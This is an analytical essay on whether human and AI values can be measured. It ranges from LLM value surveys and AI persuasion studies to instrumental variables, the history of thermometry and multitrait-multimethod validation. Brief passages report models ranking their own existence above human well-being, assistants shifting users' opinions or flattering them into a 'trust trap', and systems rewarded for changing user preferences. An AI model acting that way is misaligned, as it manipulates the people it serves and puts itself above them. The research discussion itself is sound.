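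Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, looked at surveys that try to establish which culture a model's values resemble. They tested three assumptions behind such surveys:

- The result belongs to the model and doesn't depend on how the researchers designed the survey.
- A model that agrees with a culture on some issues will also agree with it on others.
- Instructions can reliably make a model answer from a particular culture's point of view.

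They found that none of the three was dependable. Small changes in how a question presented its options could change which culture a model appeared to resemble.

Both teams could be right, because answers can be coherent without being stable. Joe in the cafeteria might give a perfectly consistent ranking of twenty foods when the cake is at the front, and a different but equally consistent one when the fruit is. Mazeika and colleagues varied the order of the options but averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent. They also required an answer of "A" or "B", so a model could never answer that two outcomes were equally good.

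The models in both studies are old, and newer ones may well be more consistent. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids part of the problem by looking inside models instead of questioning them. It finds that base models already have separate internal patterns for five kinds of moral concern, which post-training alters but doesn't create. But a model needs to represent loyalty to predict what a traitor will say, so a model with that pattern won't necessarily favour loyalty in its answers.

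A model with settled values isn't necessarily a good guide to human values. Mazeika and colleagues report that some models rank their own existence above people's well-being, which few of the people who wrote the training text can have wanted.

### What models do to their users

A model meant to measure people's values can change those values when people use it. In *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue. Afterwards, the participants' own opinions had measurably shifted.

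Other experiments used open argument. Tomašev and colleagues report that in a study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and sex. They also cite an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% for at least two months. These models are several years old, and Tomašev and colleagues think assistants are becoming more persuasive.

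A change of mind isn't always contamination. A man who gives up a conspiracy theory because a model showed him good evidence is like a pupil whose teacher showed her a proof. The comparison fits less well for someone who changed her opinion because the assistant kept finishing her sentences. None of these experiments shows a change in values as settled as the mother's concern for her daughter. Changing those would probably take more than a few conversations.

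In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2025), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot traced a bias from people to a program and back to people. Participants looked briefly at groups of faces and judged whether each group was, on the whole, happy or sad. They leaned slightly towards "sad". A program trained on their judgements leaned further the same way, and new participants became more biased after seeing its answers.

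A program trained to match people's judgements as often as possible can turn a slight tendency into a rule. Suppose people call an ambiguous group of faces sad 60% of the time. A program that also answers "sad" 60% of the time, at random, agrees with them in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always answers "sad" agrees in 60%.

Glickman and Sharot could measure the bias because they had made the pictures and knew how sad the faces were. If a model trained on slightly deferential people made its users even more deferential, researchers couldn't measure that bias in the same way, because they wouldn't know how deferential the users ought to have been.

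### An assistant that remembers who you were

Amplification isn't the only risk. An assistant that faithfully learns a person's values could also hold her to them after she has begun to change. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of this. Every simulated person has a personal assistant, and values are positions in a space. V is the person's current values, M is the assistant's picture of them, and E is the set of values that would serve her best in her present circumstances. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of friends, the changes at each step are:

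> change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)
>
> change in M = λ × (V − M)

The person moves towards what works at a rate w and towards the assistant's picture of her at a rate α, while that picture moves towards her at a rate λ. If the village woman's assistant learned how she wrote to her elders, it might keep drafting deferential letters to her new employer in the city.

Suppose circumstances change at a steady speed, and the woman and her assistant have settled into the same speed. For M to keep up, it must trail V by 1/λ steps. This pulls her back, so she has to trail E by enough to make up for it, which comes to (1 + α/λ)/w steps. With w at 0.05, the default setting in the simulations, the results are:

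| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | How far she trails her circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps |

The woman might not notice. In the model, people stop using an assistant when its picture of them seems wrong, but the gap between her and that picture depends only on λ. A stronger pull therefore leaves her further behind without making that picture seem less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*, and flattery from the assistant would make it worse.

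They call the danger *value lock-in* and illustrate it by simulating a sudden, large change in circumstances. They describe people with strongly influential assistants as trapped in their old values. In the equations above, though, the woman does eventually adapt. At the default settings, she would close half the gap in about 14 steps without an assistant, and in about 80 with one whose pull is 0.5. The simulation stopped 120 steps after the change, when more than a third of the gap would remain with that assistant. The delay is long, but it becomes permanent only if new upheavals keep arriving before people have caught up.

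The delay can spread if society's institutions follow people's values. If institutions adjust to people as fast as people adjust to circumstances, then without assistants society changes at half the speed it otherwise would. With both α and λ at 0.1, it changes at a third of that speed, and raising α to 0.5 reduces this to a seventh. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*.

None of these rates comes from measurements of real people. The paper also proves that any fixed amount of pull does harm when circumstances change steadily, but this follows almost directly from its assumptions, because the pull in its equations can only drag a person back towards her past.

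Their most important assumption is that E is the right direction. They admit that a society might be moving towards abandoning human rights, in which case an assistant that kept people attached to their old values would be protecting them. Their proposed remedy, which weakens the assistant's pull whenever a person has fallen behind E, depends on the same assumption. The assistant would also have to know what E was, and the village woman's elders and her employer would give it different answers.

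### Which self should decide

If a system can change what people want, telling it to give them what they want does not settle what it should do. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing them, because a user with new tastes may be easier to please.

In an invented example of the difficulty, an app can offer a woman either documentaries or angry talk shows. She will always rate the documentaries 6 out of 10. She rates the talk shows 3 in the first year but 10 in the second, once she has acquired the taste.

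| Whose ratings count | Documentaries | Talk shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hers each year, as she is then | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Her first-year self's, for both years | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Her final self's, for both years | 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Under two of the three rules, the app should change her. Most people would probably side with her first-year self. But if the talk shows were violin lessons, which she dislikes at first and later loves, her ratings would be identical, so any rule based only on her ratings must either allow both changes or forbid both.

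Carroll and colleagues compare several such rules and find that each either encourages influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious. An app that plans only one year ahead has no reason to manipulate her, but it will never suggest the violin. The same is true of an app that needs the approval of both her selves.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), recommends a compromise in which a person's past, present and future selves all count, with different weights. In the example, the app should choose documentaries if her first-year self gets more than four-sevenths of the weight, and talk shows if that self gets less. Someone has to set the weights, and the app's choice determines which future self there will be to consult.

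The village woman might come to enjoy arguing with her elders after a year with an assistant that encouraged her to speak up, and she could rate it ten out of ten. If the elders had chosen the assistant, she might instead have come to enjoy obeying them more than ever, and she could have given it the same rating.

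## What a measurement needs in order to separate the layers

The village woman could end up delighted with either assistant, so her ratings don't show how much of her attitude to obedience came from the assistant. Whole villages pose the same problem, because customs teach people to value obedience and people who value it keep up the customs. To measure how much the customs shape the values, or the reverse, an investigator needs something from outside that loop.

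### Two equations and a radio station

Let v be how much the people of a village value obedience, and c how strongly their culture demands it. Their inherited tendencies, such as timidity, are g, and outside influences on the culture are h. Then:

> v = a × g + b × c
>
> c = d × v + h

The investigator wants to know b, the effect of culture on values. Suppose b is really 0.6, d is 0.5 and a is 1.

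She could measure v and c in hundreds of villages and fit the best line for predicting v from c. If the villages differ only in inherited tendencies, v rises by 2 for every 1 that c rises, because the line then reflects the effect of values on culture (1 ÷ 0.5). If they differ only in outside influences, v rises by 0.6. If they differ equally and independently in both, it rises by 0.88. She can't observe g or h, so she doesn't know which case she is in. With suitable variation in g and h, data from the third case would look the same if b were 0.88 and values had no effect on culture, or if d were about 0.81 and culture had no effect on values.

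Now suppose that a new radio station praises obedient children and raises h by 1 in some of the villages. The culture there becomes more demanding by 1, so people come to value obedience more by 0.6, which makes the culture more demanding by another 0.3, and so on:

| Stage | Total rise in c | Total rise in v | Rise in v ÷ rise in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts begin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
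| After two rounds | 1.39 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| After three rounds | 1.42 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Settled | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Substituting one equation into the other gives the last row directly. Culture rises by 1 ÷ (1 − b × d), or 1 ÷ 0.7, and values rise by b times as much. Dividing the rise in values by the rise in culture cancels the effect of the loop and leaves b, so the investigator doesn't need to know a, d or g.

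Economists call h an *instrumental variable*. She can use it to find b but not d. To find d, she would need something else that changed people's values without directly changing their culture, such as a medicine that made them more timid.

### How the push can mislead

The method works only if the broadcasts affect values through culture alone. Suppose they also carry news of bandits, which frightens people into deferring to their elders whatever the customs are. If this fear adds 0.2 to v directly, the ratio is 0.73 instead of 0.6. The ratio would be 0.18 even if culture had no effect on values. The investigator would make the same mistake if the government had built its transmitters where people were already more timid. Choosing the villages by lot would prevent that, but the broadcasts would still affect values directly through the news of bandits.

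Real-world influences on culture seldom act on culture alone. Migrants' ancestry, for example, combines customs with genes and money. Engineers who retrain a language model come much closer to isolating a single influence.

The effects must also add. Suppose b is 1 in half the villages and 0.2 in the other half, perhaps because timid people learn more from their neighbours. The average is 0.6, but the investigator will find 0.71, a value no village has, because the loop is stronger in the responsive villages and they contribute more to both rises. A second radio station that reached mainly the responsive villages would give a figure close to 1, even with no fault in either station's broadcasts.

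Finally, the loop has to settle before the investigator measures. If she measures after one round, she finds 0.46. A round might take a generation, so three could take most of a century, and much else would change in the meantime.

The formula fails for loops in which each round adds more than the last. In a sect whose members compete to be the strictest, for example, b might be 1.2 and d might be 1. The formula then gives a rise in c of 1 ÷ (1 − 1.2), or −5, which would mean that praising obedience made the culture *less* demanding. In fact, the members would grow stricter until they could hardly get any stricter, and by then the effects would no longer add together.

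All of this assumes that the investigator can measure v and c. If the broadcasts only taught people to *say* that they valued obedience, her survey would still show v rising. She would need a clean reading of values to check the survey against, and nobody has one.

### Thermometers without a true temperature

Scientists once had the same problem measuring temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A set of NYU lecture notes with the same title follows the book chapter by chapter. Thermometer makers needed a *fixed point*, something that always has the same temperature, to mark a scale. But they couldn't check that its temperature was always the same without a thermometer. Early proposals included melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still.

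The boiling point of water isn't fixed either. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then boiled at 112.2°C. Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, but a century later John Aitken found that the temperature of steam depends on dust. The fixed points worked mostly by luck, because ordinary water contains enough air and ordinary air contains enough dust to keep the temperatures steady.

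The degrees in between were harder still. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26. Finding out which liquid expands evenly as it warms would require already knowing the true temperature. De Luc tried to calculate it by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts. He assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton disputed.

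In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed hardly any theory. Whatever the true temperature is, thermometers of the same type should agree with one another, a property he called *comparability*. According to the NYU notes, mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, two mercury thermometers made with different glass read 354°C and 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to 340°C, so Regnault used air thermometers.

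That didn't prove that air expands evenly. Chang points out that several types of thermometer might each have passed the test and still disagreed with one another, or none might have passed. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that Regnault could always have varied something else, so at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

Chang calls the longer process *epistemic iteration*. People first accepted instruments because the liquid rose when things felt hotter, and then used the instruments to correct what they felt. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold, but the liquid stands at the same height either way. Each new standard had to agree with the previous one only well enough to earn some trust, and people could then use it to find where the previous one had gone wrong.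 Neurath's sailors repair their ship in much the same way. Chang measures progress by qualities such as consistency and precision, because nobody can check directly whether a scale is getting closer to the truth.

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, thinks we can conclude more than that. His best example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan got a similar value from charged drops of oil, where the same jiggling was only a source of error. By 2014, physicists had measured the constant to at least nine significant figures. Isaac argues that methods with such different assumptions couldn't agree so precisely unless they were measuring something fixed in the world. This is convincing for Avogadro's constant, but measures of values rarely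 agree on even one significant figure, so the same argument supports them much less.

### Several traits, several methods

Psychologists have their own version of Regnault's test. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, start from the observation that every score reflects both the trait and the method. Someone who ticks "agree" to everything will seem to hold many attitudes strongly. With one method, or one trait, an investigator can't tell the two influences apart. Campbell and Fiske therefore measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. They look for four things:

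1. Different methods of measuring the same trait agree reasonably well.
2. They agree better than different methods of measuring *different* traits.
3. They also agree better than measures of different traits that share a method.
4. The traits are related to one another in the same way whichever method one uses.

One of their examples concerns attitudes to authority. Researchers measured people's attitudes to their father, their boss and their peers, once by interview and once with a checklist of descriptive words. These are the correlations between the two methods:

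| | Checklist: father | Checklist: boss | Checklist: peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview: father | **0.40** | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Interview: boss | 0.08 | **−0.10** | 0.11 |
| Interview: peers | 0.09 | −0.03 | **0.23** |

Each bold figure should be the highest in its row and column. The figure for fathers is, but the one for bosses is below zero, so at least one of the methods wasn't measuring people's attitude to their boss. Within the interviews, attitudes to father and boss correlated at 0.64, and a researcher who had used only interviews could easily have concluded that people have a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to father and peers correlated at 0.65, even though peers aren't authorities, so the interview itself probably produced much of the agreement.

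In most of the data Campbell and Fiske examined, the method of measurement usually affected the results more than the trait being measured did, though they hadn't gone looking for bad examples. The best data they could find came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at 0.46 for assertiveness, but at −0.07 for being self-centred.

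Campbell and Fiske acknowledge a limit to this comparison. If two methods share a flaw, all the correlations between them may rise, so an investigator can conclude only that measures of the same trait agree more than measures of different traits. They call this *relative validity* and suspect that it is the most one can hope for in practice.

### Does the comparison with temperature hold?

Researchers who study well-being already work rather like Regnault. *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) describes how these researchers test a questionnaire by checking whether its results fit everything else they know, a procedure called *construct validation*. A popular five-question scale of life satisfaction passed partly because people answered its questions in similar ways, and partly because the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois correlated at 0.43 with ratings from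 a long interview. Alexandrova and Haybron think the procedure is sound in principle and compare it to Chang's account of thermometry.

Measures that resemble each other agree more closely. Replication Index's *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* reports correlations of 0.62 to 0.68 between the scale and single questions about life satisfaction. Some of that extra agreement may come from the shared method, but we can't tell how much from these two sets of figures, because the interviews also covered a somewhat different subject, how active people had remained and how much they directed their own learning.

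Alexandrova and Haybron argue that in practice the tests pass too many questionnaires. Questions about life satisfaction track income more closely, while questions about feelings track things such as respect and having friends to count on. Both patterns seem plausible, so both kinds of questionnaire pass, and choosing between them requires a view about what well-being is. Another popular questionnaire asks whether people feel "alert" and "attentive" but not whether they feel joy or anxiety, because its designers used statistics to shorten a long list of English mood words. Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to also check for *normative validity*, meaning that a measure should reflect what is important about the thing it measures.

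That is sensible advice for well-being but awkward for someone trying to read values cleanly. She could not decide whether her questionnaire covered what matters to people without views about what matters, which her upbringing helped form. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (2023) argues that construct validation fails to answer one kind of sceptic about measuring well-being, roughly one who denies that empirical methods can settle what well-being is.

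Some conclusions hold however these disputes are settled. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, on The Brains Blog, Alexandrova gives the example of unaccompanied refugee children in a European winter. Each child is different, but all of them need safety, food and care, and without these they are doing very badly by any reasonable measure.

Agreement can also come from a shared bias. Suppose a survey of how much people value obedience correlates at 0.6 with their neighbours' reports. Real differences in values might account for the whole 0.6, or for only 0.2, with the other 0.4 coming from differences in how much people want to look respectable to interviewers and neighbours. If the same wish also inflates how much people seem to value honesty and thrift, Campbell and Fiske's comparison will show signs of the bias, because different traits measured by different methods will correlate too. The comparison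 will miss the bias if people exaggerate only how much they value obedience.

Agreement among imperfect methods can still count as evidence if the methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much a piece of clay shrank, but his critics preferred other methods. In a passage quoted in the NYU notes, Chang remarks that these were as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. They included timing how long an object took to cool and measuring the expansion of air, which are unlikely to share the same errors. Surveys, interviews and neighbours' reports are more likely to share errors, because they all depend on what people are willing to show one another.

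### When the question changes the answer

Measurements in thermometry could disturb what they measured. Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel he poured them into warmed or cooled the mixture. Chang's solution, as described in the NYU notes, is to measure the mixture, bring the vessel to that temperature, and repeat the experiment with fresh fluids.

Suppose the mixture would be at 10 degrees by itself and the vessel pulls it 30% of the way towards its own temperature. A vessel at 0 gives a reading of 7. If each new vessel starts at the previous reading, the next readings are 9.1 and 9.73, and they approach 10.

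Suppose an interviewer's expectations pull a woman's values in the same way. She values obedience at 10, he expects 0, and the interview moves her to 7. He adjusts his expectation to 7 and asks again. She now values obedience at 7, so she says 7, and she will give the same answer however often he returns. His interviews are perfectly self-consistent, even though she valued obedience at 10 before the first one.

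The fluids were fresh each time, but the woman has already been questioned. The interviewer could avoid this problem by questioning a new random sample of villagers in every round. His estimate would get closer and closer to the village's average, but he still wouldn't know what this woman valued before anybody asked her.

A mother who gives different answers at a hospital bed and after a seminar may not have had a definite value to find. Regnault's test relies on what Chang calls the *principle of single value*, that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation. So if two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same oil bath, at least one of them is wrong. The mother's answers may both be right, because she may value different things in the two places. Campbell and Fiske similarly allow that when two methods give different results, one or both may be bad,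 or the trait may not be a single thing.

### Which readings are within reach

None of these methods could measure values unshaped by inherited tendencies or culture, because in the two equations people with neither have a v of 0, which leaves nothing to measure. Comparing instruments can give a robust reading, but how robust depends on how much the methods differ. Varying the wording of a survey is therefore a weak test, and it is better to compare what people say they value with what they give up for it and with what strangers observe.

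An outside push that meets the conditions can separate the layers for the people it reached. Even then, "how much of this is culture?" can have two correct answers. For example, in a village where a × g and h are both 7, b is 0.6 and d is 0.5, v settles at 16 and c at 15.

| If this stopped | v would fall from 16 to | So its contribution is |
|---|---|---|
| People learning from their culture | 7 | 9 |
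| The outside influence on the culture | 10 | 6 |

The figures differ by 3 because some of what the culture teaches came from the villagers' own timidity. A law against teaching obedience would remove that part of the teaching, but closing the radio station would not.

Both figures also assume a scale with a real zero. Water at 20°C is not twice as hot as water at 10°C, because zero on that scale is only the melting point of ice. A questionnaire's zero is just as arbitrary, so explaining why one village values obedience more than another is more defensible than dividing up the 16.

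Neither figure would be an authoritative reading. The elders could take the 9 as proof that they raise their daughters well, and a reformer could take it as the amount of obedience the daughters would be better off without.
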